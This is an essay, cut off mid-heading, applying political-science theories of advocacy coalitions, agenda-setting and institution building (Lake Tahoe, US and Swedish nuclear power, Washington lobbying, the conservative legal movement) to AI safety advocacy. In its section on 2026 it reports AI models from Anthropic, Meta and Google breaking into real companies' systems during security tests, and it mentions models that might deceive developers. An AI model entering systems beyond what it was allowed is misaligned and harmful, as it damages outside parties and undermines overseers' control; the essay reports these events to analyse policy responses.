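# Advocacy coalitions and long-term institution building in technology policy, and what they imply for AI safety

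## Advocacy coalitions and durable influence defined

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Some of the work is technical, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. The rest is political, because a safety method protects people only if the companies building the strongest models use it, and many people in the field doubt that every company will do so without rules. Funders have paid for fellowships, training programmes and think tanks as well as lobbying on particular bills, and people in the field disagree about whether that money is well spent. Laws take years to pass, a later government can repeal them, and AI companies can hire lobbyists too. People who worry about AI for other reasons, such as jobs or copyright, could be allies or a distraction.

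Political scientists have studied similar struggles over clean air, nuclear power and offshore drilling. One of their most widely used tools is the advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created in the 1980s. It explains policy change by competition, over a decade or more, among advocacy coalitions, which are sets of actors who share core beliefs about a policy area and coordinate their behaviour to turn those beliefs into policy. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith disliked the textbook model of policy as a cycle of stages, in which an issue reaches the agenda, a legislature acts and an agency carries out the law, because it describes the order of events but not their causes. Wellstead (2017), in *Plus ça change, plus c’est la même chose?*, analysed 737 peer-reviewed publications that cite Sabatier's 1988 paper on the framework.

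### The framework step by step

The analysis starts from a policy subsystem, meaning the set of people and institutions regularly involved in one policy topic in one territory. Weible and Nohrstedt explain in *The advocacy coalition framework* that Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith counted anyone who tries to influence the topic, including scientists, consultants and journalists. Earlier scholars had pictured American policy-making as an "iron triangle" of congressional committees, agencies and interest groups. Subsystems nest and overlap. A city's water policy sits inside a region's and overlaps with the city's transport policy. US federal AI policy similarly overlaps with copyright, export controls on chips and the consumer law of fifty states.

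People in a subsystem cannot process everything that happens in it, so they filter events through their beliefs, which Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith sorted into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general values that a person applies in every policy area, such as how to weigh liberty against security. Policy core beliefs are a coalition's basic commitments about one policy area. Secondary beliefs concern narrow matters such as the design of a rule. In AI policy, someone might hold as a deep core belief that the living owe a great deal to future generations, as a policy core belief that governments should check the most capable models before release, and as a secondary belief that the checks should start at a certain amount of computing power. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected people to compromise on the computing threshold long before they compromised on government checks, so an opponent who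 accepts a different threshold has not necessarily changed sides.

Members of an advocacy coalition share beliefs and coordinate in what Weible and Nohrstedt call "a nontrivial manner". Coordination can be weak, as when groups swap information or adjust their plans to avoid conflicting, or strong, as when they write and carry out a plan together. Anyone who would benefit from a coalition's victory has a reason to let others do the work, but the framework's scholars give three reasons why coalitions form anyway. First, people who already agree can work together easily. Second, weak coordination takes little effort. Third, people in a bitter conflict tend to overrate both the power and the malice of their opponents, which makes not taking part look more dangerous than it is. This tendency, called the devil shift, rests on a finding from psychology that people remember losses better than gains.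 It helps a coalition recruit, but it also gives members a poor estimate of what the other side can do and would accept.

Coalitions use six kinds of resource: formal legal authority to make decisions, public opinion, information, supporters they can mobilise, money, and skilful leadership. Legal authority matters most, since a dominant coalition by definition controls it. A young field with expert staff and rich donors starts with information and money, and has to win legal authority or rely on officials who agree with it. Researchers have found between one and five coalitions in most subsystems. Sometimes two coalitions alternate in winning for decades, and sometimes one governs for a long time because its opponents are absent or badly organised. Policy brokers may mediate between coalitions, mainly to keep conflict within acceptable limits and reach a reasonable solution. A broker can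 be a civil servant, a legislator or a scientist, so researchers have to identify brokers by their behaviour.

The framework separates major policy change, which alters the policy core of a government programme, from minor change in its secondary aspects. Four routes can lead to major change:

- An event outside the subsystem, such as a recession or a change of government, which people inside the subsystem can hardly control.
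- An event inside it, such as a disaster, a scandal or a visible policy failure. Blame sticks more readily here, because the people in charge of the topic are easier to hold responsible. A serious accident caused by an AI system would belong under this heading.
- Learning, defined as a lasting change in thought or intention that comes from experience and bears on someone's policy beliefs.
- A negotiated agreement between coalitions. It becomes likely in a "hurting stalemate", when both sides find the present situation unacceptable and neither has another venue to try.

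Because of the condition on venues, the framework gives little reason to expect a settlement in Congress as long as either side in the US debate over AI can take its case to a state legislature or a court.

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith at first named only outside events as necessary for major change, and did not claim they were sufficient. Sabatier and Christopher Weible added the other three routes in 2007, and Weible and Nohrstedt later reworded the hypothesis to say that at least one of the four is necessary, but even several together may not be enough. The original framework also included the hypothesis that a policy's core will not change while the coalition that created it remains in power in that jurisdiction, unless a higher jurisdiction imposes a change. Later reviewers count this imposition as a fifth route. An American example is preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides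 state laws on the same subject.

Learning within a coalition is common and mostly reinforces what its members already think. The framework's scholars expect opponents to learn most from each other when conflict is moderate, so that rivals pay attention without digging in, and when forums are prestigious enough that experts from both sides must attend and follow professional norms. They also expect more learning between opponents on problems with accepted quantitative data, and on natural systems, which don't act strategically as companies do. By this reasoning, AI is a hard subject for such learning. Researchers can measure what a current model does, but they have no agreed theory of what a far more capable one would do, and many of the actors in the subsystem are firms with strategies of their own.

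### Four things that are easily confused with a coalition

An interest group is an organisation that presses for its members' interests. It may belong to an advocacy coalition, which can also include the officials it lobbies and the reporters who cover it. One of the framework's hypotheses is that leaders of groups that exist for a cause have less freedom in what they say and which positions they take than leaders of groups that exist for their members' material benefit. For example, a trade association can drop a demand if it gets enough in return, but the head of an environmental charity who does so may lose members.

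Critics have long complained that scholars using the framework neglect self-interest. In *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, Pechmann and Hinkel (2026) respond by adding a category of "material beliefs" to describe how self-interested actors deal with those who pursue broader social goals. Studies of AI policy need a similar category because companies have so much money at stake.

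An epistemic community, a term that the political scientist Peter Haas popularised, is a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes. Researchers might agree on how a model could come to deceive its developers but have no common view on licensing law. They would become part of an advocacy coalition when they agreed on what government should do and began to work together for it. A social movement draws large numbers of people, many with no professional role in the subsystem, into protest and other public action. A coalition may have a movement behind it as one of the six resources, but does not need one.

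The hardest case to recognise is the coalition of convenience, in which groups back the same vote or bill for different reasons, without shared policy core beliefs. At the time of the vote, it looks like an advocacy coalition. *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process* (Zafonte and Sabatier, 2004) examined the difference using American car-pollution policy from 1963 to 1989. Other scholars had found evidence for both short-lived and long-lived coalitions, but Zafonte and Sabatier suspected that their methods were flawed because few had followed the same actors for long and most had combined disputes over fundamental interests with disputes over secondary ones. Two groups that agree on a labelling rule and then oppose each other on liability were probably never in the same advocacy coalition. A single vote cannot show whether groups share policy core beliefs, so an AI safety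 group that has won one alongside child-protection or labour groups does not yet know whether they are long-term allies.

### Lake Tahoe, 1964 to 2001

Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, is famous for its clear water. As building spread around the shore, more sediment and nutrients ran into the lake, and environmentalists, property owners, casinos and two state governments fought over how much construction to allow. Sabatier studied the dispute several times. His 1993 study with Anne Brasher covers 1964 to 1985, and its main finding is in the title, *From Vague Consensus to Clearly Differentiated Coalitions*.

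Researchers cannot rely on people in 1985 to report accurately what they believed in 1964, so they use dated public documents. They collect statements by agencies, firms and citizens' groups, for instance from hearings, and write a codebook with a scale for each belief. A policy core item for Tahoe might run from "protect the lake even if building has to stop" to "owners may build as they see fit"; a secondary item might concern how much of a lot an owner may pave. Coders score each statement, and a second coder independently scores a sample as a check. Actors whose scores on the core items stay close for years may form a coalition, but researchers also need evidence of coordination, such as joint testimony, shared information or common plans, which they often get from interviews and questionnaires. People say in public what they think will work, which may differ from what they believe, but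 the documents allow comparisons across decades that memory does not.

Early agreement of the kind Sabatier and Brasher found is easy to reach, because nearly everyone can favour a clear lake until a rule stops somebody from building a house. The competing interests then fought for control of the regional planning agency. A Nevada Legislature summary for a 1979 bill describes a plan to replace the agency's 10-member board, dominated by local representatives, with a 14-member board dominated by state-level ones, and to require the agency to set environmental thresholds. Changes to the regional plan would generally need a majority of the members from each state, so half of one state's delegation could block them. The two states and Congress agreed on a revised compact in 1980.

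By the mid-1990s the fight had eased somewhat. High Country News reported in 1997 that the agency, conservationists and casino owners had begun to back the same plans for tourism and environmental repair. But the peace was fragile. The same report describes a man with a grudge against the agency who was shot dead in a confrontation and had apparently intended to kill members of its board. McDavitt's *The Lake Tahoe Collaborative Partnership* reports that national, state and local politicians met residents and interest groups at the lake that summer to discuss its future, while its clarity was still declining.

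In *Coalitions, Science, and Belief Change*, Weible and Sabatier (2009) studied this shift by comparing questionnaires from 1984, when the subsystem was adversarial, with questionnaires from 2001, when it was collaborative. Some of the opponents' beliefs had converged. Participants did not rely more on science than before, although advocates of collaboration often promise that they will. The comparison covers one lake at two points 17 years apart, and much else changed in between, so it cannot show that collaboration caused the convergence. Still, Tahoe should have been an easy case for learning from science, because anyone can measure the central fact in dispute, the clarity of the water.

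The findings depend on the period studied. An observer would have seen consensus in the 1960s, entrenched camps by 1985, and a partial easing of the conflict by 2001. American politicians have fought seriously over rules for advanced AI for only a few years, which is too short a time to know which of today's alignments will last.

### Durable influence as four outcomes

A group can succeed in politics in four ways that often come apart, and durable influence means having all of them.

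An advocacy coalition can draw attention to its issue, through legislative hearings and press coverage. It can get a policy adopted as a statute, regulation or other binding government decision. That policy can survive a change of government, keeping its substance and budget after people who opposed it take office. The coalition can also staff the institutions that carry out the policy, so that people who share its core beliefs work in the agencies, courts and standards bodies that apply it to particular cases. A famous coalition may never get a law passed, and a law that does pass may be carried out by officials who see no point in it.

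Most research on the advocacy coalition framework concerns only one of these outcomes, adoption. On survival, Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's second hypothesis is that a policy's core is safe while the coalition that enacted it holds power. If so, a policy's survival in the years just after adoption is weak evidence that it will last, and the test comes when that coalition loses an election. By then the policy may have altered the coalitions, a process that *Explaining Advocacy Coalition Change with Policy Feedback* (Schmid, Sewerin and Schmidt, 2019) examines. On staffing, another hypothesis is that administrative agencies usually take more moderate positions than their interest-group allies. If so, a safety organisation that places its people in an agency should expect them to take somewhat more moderate positions than its own. The fourth outcome is distinct because a bill can change who decides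 as well as what they have to decide, as the 1979 bill would have done for Tahoe's planning board.

### How well the framework has held up

Weible, Sabatier and McQueen (2009), in *Themes and Variations*, reviewed 80 applications of the framework from nearly 20 years and found that it suited many subjects. Pierce, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *There and Back Again*, catalogued 161 more from 2007 to 2014, by over 130 first authors in 25 countries, most of them outside the United States. The largest share dealt with environment and energy, and qualitative methods were the most common. This range shows that scholars can use the framework's vocabulary in many settings. It is weaker evidence that the hypotheses are true, because a scholar who starts with the concept of coalitions can usually find them in a dispute.

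The evidence for particular hypotheses is mixed. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected the line-up of allies and opponents on major controversies to stay fairly stable for a decade or so. Weible and Nohrstedt list studies, including the Tahoe study, that together show both stability and defection. The evidence on learning between opponents is also mixed. One study of Danish pharmacy policy found such learning in policy core beliefs, where the theory says it should be rare.

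The most detailed analysis of policy change is *Policy Change* (2017), which covers 148 policy processes described in 67 articles. Pierce's conference abstract on the same articles, *Policy Change and the Advocacy Coalition Framework*, reports that coders agreed at least 80 percent of the time and that agreement beyond chance was at least moderate. The counts below are second-hand, taken from Knowt's *Policy Change*, a set of study notes on the article. Policy changed in 131 of the processes and did not change in 17. Most cases of change involved more than one route, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

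| Present in the case | Policy changed (131) | Policy stayed put (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside event | 78 (60%) | 10 (59%) |
| Learning | 73 (56%) | 7 (41%) |
| Negotiated agreement | 41 (31%) | 2 (12%) |
| Order from a higher jurisdiction | 20 (15%) | 0 |
| Inside event | 13 (10%) | 1 (6%) |
| Minority coalition mobilised | 81 (62%) | 8 (47%) |
| Dominant coalition reaffirmed its beliefs | 32 (24%) | 10 (59%) |
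| Dominant coalition changed its beliefs | 29 (22%) | 0 |

Outside events turn up just as often where nothing changed as where something did. Seventeen cases are few, and scholars prefer to write about change, so the right-hand column is a rough guide at best. But it supports the main criticism of the framework, that its scholars define outside shocks too loosely and explain too much with them. Almost any policy change comes within ten years after some election, recession or swing in public opinion. Scholars may also count public opinion as either an outside event or a coalition's resource, and national subsystems have such porous borders that "outside" is partly the researcher's choice. Fullerton, Heikkila and colleagues, who work within the framework, concede in *The Antecedents and Evolution of Policy Change* that most studies of policy change describe a single case and confirm one or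 more of the routes. Dowding (2018) is harsher. In *The advocacy coalition framework*, Dowding checks whether anyone would believe the opposite of the hypotheses, and concludes that most are fairly trivial and few have much evidence behind them. The claim that people give up secondary beliefs before core ones does look close to a definition of "core".

The mix of cases is another concern in applying them to AI. Only 4 of the 131 changes concerned science and technology, against 54 in environment and energy. In foreign and defence policy, which AI increasingly touches, 4 of the 7 cases ended with no change. The study also can't show how often public attention leads to a law, because the reviewers assumed that every policy change involved heightened attention and did not code for it.

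The framework's defenders can answer part of this. The Danish result shows that the hypotheses can fail, so they are not truisms. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith argued that a coalition has to exploit a shock for policy to change, though Weible and Nohrstedt admit that how coalitions do so is "largely unknown from a theoretical perspective". The lower rows of the table show that where policy did not change, the dominant coalition had usually reaffirmed its beliefs, and had never changed them or been replaced by a new dominant coalition. This is partly true by construction, since coalitions in power that change their beliefs tend to change their policies, but it suggests studying the dominant coalition rather than the shock. Researchers are still revising the theory, and *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Jenkins-Smith and Weible, 2025) collects eleven recent case studies and proposes adaptations.

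The revision most useful to a political strategist comes from *Advocacy Coalitions, Power and Policy Change* (Heinmiller, 2023), which replaces the loose phrase "in power" with control of a veto player, someone whose consent a change requires. While defenders of the status quo control even one veto player, major change is blocked regardless of outside events. Once they control none, it becomes possible but not certain. Washington has many veto players, including a committee chair, 41 senators willing to filibuster, and the president. After an AI accident or an election, it would help safety advocates to ask which of these positions has changed hands. If they had a statute to defend, controlling one veto player would let them block major changes to it.

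## How issues reach the agenda and why most policy stays put

Officials and legislators have time for only a small part of what lobbyists, voters and their own staff bring them. Political scientists call the problems that get their attention the agenda. A coalition may face no determined opponent among the veto players and still get nothing, because none of them is paying attention to its issue. Two theories try to explain how issues reach the agenda, and they lead to different advice for advocates.

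### Kingdon's policy windows

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, published his theory in 1984 after studying how Washington dealt with health and transport. He described three streams of activity that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem because of a statistic, complaints about an existing programme, or a dramatic event. In the policy stream, specialists draft and criticise ideas, often long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure campaigns, and changes in who governs or holds seats in the legislature.

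A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, making change possible. Someone still has to connect the three, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. Many of them spend years with one proposal, looking for a problem to attach it to.

Disasters can open policy windows, but most don't. *Crisis and Perspectives on Policy Change*, a study of Swedish counter-terrorism policy, reviews Kingdon's explanation. A plane crash kills hundreds of people at once, while failures in health care happen one patient at a time and become a public problem only when someone adds them up. An event also needs what Kingdon called accompaniment, which means it has to confirm something people already half believed or follow a similar event, since officials can dismiss the first as a fluke. The Swedish study suggests another reason plane crashes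 get much more attention than car crashes, which kill far more people in total. Drivers control their own cars, but plane passengers depend on companies and agencies, so the public has someone to blame and legislators have someone to regulate. Both explanations imply that a chatbot that gives thousands of users slightly bad advice would get less attention than an AI agent that breaks into one hospital's network.

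More information about such a break-in would reduce uncertainty about how it happened, but it could still be seen as a computer crime, a product defect or an early sign that people were losing control of AI. Policy entrepreneurs promote competing interpretations because each suits different proposals.

The theory is hard to test. It leaves a lot to chance, scholars disagree about whether the streams are really independent, and observers tend to recognise a window only after a law has passed. Nikolaos Zahariadis derived a sharper prediction. When a problem opens the window, people look for a solution to that problem, and when politics opens it, they look for a problem that suits a solution they already have. The Swedish study offers a counterexample, in which a problem opened the window but the government did not choose its response to fit that problem. It set up an anti-terrorist team after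 an assassin killed Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986. If this is common, the proposal that passes after a disaster may be the one most readily available, whether or not it would have prevented the disaster.

### Long stability and sudden bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed punctuated equilibrium theory in 1993, borrowing the name from evolutionary biology. They wanted to explain why the same political system leaves most policies alone for decades and then quickly overturns a few of them.

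In their account, an iron triangle or other closed group of specialists usually runs a policy. The group keeps control through a policy image, the way people commonly describe and understand the subject, and a venue, the institution with authority over it. While the image is technical or flattering, outsiders see no reason to get involved. When critics change the image, other committees, courts or state governments have a reason to claim a share of the subject. Their hearings and rulings produce more critical coverage, which attracts more institutions. Each step makes the next more likely, so change is slow to start but fast once it does. Eventually new institutions take over the subject and another quiet period begins.

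Baumgartner and Jones look for this pattern in the size of policy changes. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) study what drives changes in policy outputs instead of comparing their levels. In federal spending from 1948 to 2000, across 60 categories, most annual changes were very small, a few were huge, and fewer were moderate than if governments had adjusted policy steadily. Jones and Baumgartner attribute this to friction, meaning that scarce attention and institutional hurdles hold a policy in place until the pressure is great enough to move it a long way.

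Kingdon's theory is about the moment when a decision becomes possible, which he calls a policy window, and it suggests that advocates should have a draft ready. Baumgartner and Jones focus more on how an issue is described and who decides it. Their theory suggests that advocates should change the description and then take the case to an institution whose members will see it differently. Policy windows close, but a new institution can remain after the public interest that created it has faded.

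### American nuclear power

In the two decades after the Second World War, US nuclear power was a clear example of a closed policy group. Congress assigned the Atomic Energy Commission to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and gave a single joint House-Senate committee authority over the subject. Press coverage was mostly admiring.

Nuclear power's image worsened before its institutions changed. Baumgartner and Jones classified magazine article titles as favourable or unfavourable and found that the balance turned against nuclear power around the end of the 1960s. In the same years, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists funded by the Atomic Energy Commission, publicly disputed its radiation standards. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces what safety culture the industry had to the movements against plants such as Diablo Canyon in California. To be credible, members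 of these movements had to learn regulatory law and each plant's specific faults. Most of the public had not yet turned against nuclear power in 1971, when 58 percent of Americans were willing to have a nuclear plant in their community, according to a poll cited by the Los Angeles Times (1994).

The institutions changed next. In 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the commission to take environmental damage seriously when it licensed plants. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to promote the industry. California restricted new plants in 1976, and in 1977 Congress abolished the joint committee and divided its work among several other committees. Regulators added safety requirements throughout the decade. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 and placed no new orders for decades after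 1978.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came in March 1979, after the nuclear industry had already lost its favourable image, its protective committee and most of its new business. According to The Nation, more regulation and tougher enforcement followed the accident. *Point Predictions and the Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, a statistical study of federal nuclear policy, also links decisive changes in the nuclear budget to attention from Congress and the president.

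A good economic objection to this story is that utilities might have stopped ordering reactors without any protest, because demand for electricity grew more slowly and borrowing became more expensive after the 1973 oil crisis. Opponents and new regulators probably made plants slower and more expensive to build, but we cannot tell from the sequence of events how much of the collapse they caused. The press may also have been unfair. The Los Angeles Times describes a 13-year study of seven news outlets that found their nuclear coverage too negative. That would not count against Baumgartner and Jones, since an inaccurate image can still change policy.

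*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on an online forum, applies the case to AI. It defines a warning shot as an event in which AI visibly causes significant but not catastrophic damage, and recommends that advocates influence the media beforehand, perhaps with realistic fiction. The accident offers some support, since *The China Syndrome*, a film about trouble at a reactor, had opened 12 days earlier. But by then the opponents of nuclear power had also spent a decade in licensing hearings and courts.

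### Sweden after the same accident

Sweden built 12 large commercial reactors at four sites between 1972 and 1985, at first mostly with domestic technology (Pawlik and Zylka 2026, *Swedish Nuclear Energy Renaissance*). The conflict over nuclear power played out through the political parties. The Center Party came out against it in 1973 and left the governing coalition over it in 1978 (NTI, *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-out*).

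After Three Mile Island, Swedish leaders decided to hold a referendum on nuclear power. In his dissertation, *Crisis and Policy Reformcraft*, the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt concluded from internal government documents that strategic considerations explained the decision better than anything leaders had learned from the accident about reactor safety. A general election was due in September 1979, and holding the referendum the following year kept a divisive question out of the campaign.

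Sweden's referendum was advisory, and every option on the ballot included an eventual phase-out of nuclear power. The options that allowed the reactors under construction to be completed won, so Sweden finished its twelfth reactor five years after the vote. Parliament set a 2010 deadline for the phase-out but later abandoned it. By 2026 the government was planning new plants.

The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse, and its fallout reached Sweden, but the government decided not to speed up the phase-out. Nohrstedt found that the mobilisation of the anti-nuclear minority could not explain this decision, and that learning and strategic action explained it better. He also identified temporary openings in policymaking venues and in the line-up of coalitions, but argued that they did not affect how leaders handled the crises. His study covers only two decisions in one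 country, but he used internal documents, which makes his account of motives stronger than one based on speeches or newspapers.

In the United States, opponents of nuclear power found new venues and used them against the industry. In Sweden, party leaders chose the new venue, a referendum, which let them contain the conflict. An AI safety group that wins a national commission or a summit after an accident should therefore ask who proposed it and what decisions it can make.

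### What happened to 98 lobbying issues

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often advocates succeed, because scholars and journalists choose them for their drama. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) tried to avoid this bias by sampling the issues Washington lobbyists were working on. They drew organisations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, giving more active ones a greater chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each one which federal issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, ranging from permanent normal trade relations with China to the sale of bear organs. The team interviewed 315 people and followed each issue for about four years.

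After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the issues, and after four years it had still not changed on 58. Of the 40 changes, 13 were modest and 27 significant, as one would expect from friction. Lobbyists had usually been working on their issues for a long time, and on 62 issues they were active both before and after the two years of interviews.

Resources were a poor predictor of which side won. The researchers treated everyone who wanted the same outcome as one side and scored its resources on a ten-part index that included lobbying spending, campaign contributions and former officials on the payroll. The correlation between that score and success after four years was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Depending on the measure, the side with more resources won between 45 and 56 percent of the time. The publisher's description of *Lobbying and Policy Change*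 says that resources explain less than five percent of the difference between success and failure.

Most policy stays put partly because rich groups often oppose each other, and partly because each side mixes rich groups with poorer ones. Telephone companies, for example, paid for an entire campaign to abolish a 3 percent excise tax and recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to be its public face, but the campaign failed.

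Money matters slightly more in the researchers' statistical models than in these simple comparisons. Among sides that wanted change, the coefficients imply that each extra point of advantage on the resource index roughly doubled the odds of a better result after two years. After four years this effect had almost disappeared. Among defenders of existing policy, it shrank but did not disappear. Opposition from the executive branch mattered more, cutting a challenger's odds after two years by over 80 percent. About 40 percent of the important advocates were themselves government officials, so it is misleading to picture most of these fights as lobbyists against government.

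Public attention was a weak predictor too.

| Attention to the issue | Issues | No change | Modest change | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | 20 | 2 | 7 |
| Moderate | 35 | 23 | 6 | 6 |
| High | 27 | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Very high | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Policy changed on 19 of the 34 more prominent issues (the bottom two rows) and on 21 of the 64 less prominent ones (the top two). Baumgartner and colleagues found that the pattern across the whole table was not statistically significant, and grouping the rows after seeing the numbers makes the difference look firmer than it is. Baumgartner and colleagues also doubt that prominence caused the changes. Three of the four very prominent issues with significant change were major presidential initiatives, and the president's involvement probably attracted the attention.

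### Money before the fight begins

The strongest objection to the findings on money is that they start too late, with issues that already had a lobbyist. Baumgartner and colleagues themselves note that the organisations that supplied the issues were considerably richer than others active on the same issues, and that almost nobody was lobbying to raise the minimum wage or expand unemployment benefits. Existing policy also reflects earlier victories. If banks won favourable rules years ago, a study of recent disputes may find them losing half the time while they keep most of what they have.

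In *Who cares about the lobbying agenda?* (2012), Kimball, Baumgartner and others from the same team compared the 98 issues with polls that asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. The lobbyists' priorities did not resemble the public's. More than 70 percent of the issues never appeared on network television news during the study period. Rich and poor respondents named much the same problems, so lobbyists were neglecting the priorities of both.

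Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying*, reexamined the 98 issues and found that business did worse than citizen groups when it met opposition, but far better than other advocates on the rare issues where nobody opposed it. This suggests that AI safety groups could achieve something just by opposing an obscure provision that would otherwise go unopposed.

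The agenda bias may also help AI safety, because the field has wealthy donors and, until recently, few voters who cared about it. Money can keep an unpopular or obscure subject in front of officials for years. The side with less money won half of the lobbying disputes in the sample, but the sample predates super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections and which AI investors used in the 2026 midterms. That result may not hold when the other side can also threaten a legislator's seat.

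### Attention to AI, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people were using a kind of AI that few outside the industry had followed. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Leaders of the nuclear industry had never described their own product this way, and the statement gave journalists a respectable source for an alarming image of AI. In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute.

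The interest faded quickly. Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at a British think tank, describes in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* how the same series of summits had become an "AI Action Summit" in Paris by early 2025. There the US vice president, JD Vance, said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone suggests that changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI may explain the shift. Most of these belong to Kingdon's politics stream, and all of them could have happened without the problem becoming less serious. Some of what governments had built survived, including laws such as the EU's AI Act. The two institutes also stayed open, under new names that left out the word "safety".

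Whittlestone recommended drafting rules that were not yet politically possible, so that they would be ready when interest next rose, perhaps after a striking new capability or a serious failure. In the meantime, advocates could pursue measures that genuinely served other goals, such as better crisis planning. This is Kingdon's advice, and it suited the events of 2026.

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, August 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked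 another company during testing*; The Indian Express, September 2026, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). The involvement of three companies made it hard for officials to dismiss the first case as a fluke.

Also in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported a surge of public attention to AI risk around the resignation. The incidents and the resignation came so close together that nobody can say how much of the surge each caused. They probably reinforced each other, because a departing insider gave the public a reason to see the break-ins as symptoms of a larger problem. Gofman and Tamplin had played a similar role in the debate over nuclear power.

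The 2023 surge in coverage lasted little more than a year. To judge whether the current surge will have more lasting effects, Baumgartner and Jones would look at which institutions take up the subject and whether they keep it after coverage falls. Four years have now passed since ChatGPT's release. *Lobbying and Policy Change* also followed its issues for four years, and policy had not changed on most of them.

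### Concern and votes

Americans are worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reported that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought development was too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in each. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

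Because the polls asked different questions, their agreement is good evidence that the worry is real and not a product of one pollster's wording. It is weak evidence about how people will vote, since someone can tell a pollster that AI might threaten human survival and then vote on prices or immigration, and answering "somewhat concerned" commits them to nothing. An open question, like the one Kimball and colleagues used, measures priority better because respondents have to think of the problem themselves. It would be better still to ask voters whether they would abandon a candidate they otherwise liked because of that candidate's position on AI.

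Kimball and colleagues cite research finding that government follows the public's priorities more closely when setting its agenda than when making laws. Widespread worry about AI could therefore produce hearings and speeches well before it produces statutes. American opponents of nuclear power began winning in court when most people would still have accepted a reactor nearby. AI safety groups start with a worried public, but they don't yet know how many of those people would change their vote over AI.

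## The conservative legal movement as a case of institution building

Republicans won five of the six US presidential elections from 1968 to 1988, but for much of that time conservatives saw little of the legal change they wanted. Liberals dominated the law schools and the organised bar, and because federal judges serve for life and professors have tenure, winning the presidency did not quickly change who interpreted the law.

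Some conservatives responded by building their own institutions over about three decades. The standard history is *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) by the political scientist Steven Teles, which draws on interviews with leading figures and the internal papers of the main organisations. Luke Muehlhauser (2017) retold that history in a study of how young fields grow, written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. He chose his cases partly because they resembled AI safety in 2016, and he thought Teles's book might be the most impressive of the more than 50 histories he had read or skimmed.

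### The network conservatives faced

Teles calls the conservatives' opponent the liberal legal network, meaning the lawyers, professors and organisations that won new rights in court and protected those rights even after electoral support for them had begun to weaken. The network took about thirty years to form. The New Deal created federal agencies in the 1930s, and the liberal lawyers who staffed them later moved into private firms, law faculties, civil rights groups and the American Bar Association. In the 1950s the Ford Foundation began spending heavily on legal aid and on fellowships at leading law schools. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that states must provide lawyers for defendants who could not afford one, which created jobs that tended to attract left-leaning lawyers. Law students in the 1960s demanded training that served social justice, and their schools opened more legal clinics.

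Each part helped the others. According to a review of Teles in the Claremont Review of Books, Ford's money for clinics produced more activist professors and supplied labour for public interest law firms, which sue on behalf of a cause. The foundations then got leaders of the bar to defend their grants. Ford also paid for most of the environmental law groups that opened between 1967 and 1971, and their lawsuits delayed the Trans-Alaska pipeline by more than three years.

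### The first conservative law firms

Business groups were the first to fight back. Lewis Powell, a former president of the American Bar Association who soon joined the Supreme Court, wrote a 1971 memorandum for the US Chamber of Commerce accusing business leaders of appeasing their critics. The Pacific Legal Foundation opened in 1973 with support from the California Chamber of Commerce, which was alarmed by the pipeline delay. Edwin Meese, who worked for Ronald Reagan when Reagan was governor of California, gives another motive in an article from the Atlantic Legal Foundation, a similar firm. He writes that federally funded lawyers had been obstructing Reagan's welfare reforms and nobody was arguing the other side in court. Other such firms soon opened in Denver, the Midwest and elsewhere.

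Most of these firms achieved little. Because each one covered a region, its lawyers took whatever cases came up there and did not become experts in any issue. The firms also depended on local businessmen, who stopped supporting free markets when a state rule favoured their own company. The most important decisions were by then being made in Washington. The firms could slow down a liberal lawsuit, but they had no programme of their own to argue for. To raise money by post, they had to show donors a long list of cases, so they filed amicus briefs (written arguments from someone who is not a party to the case), which seldom influenced the judges.

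### The Horowitz report

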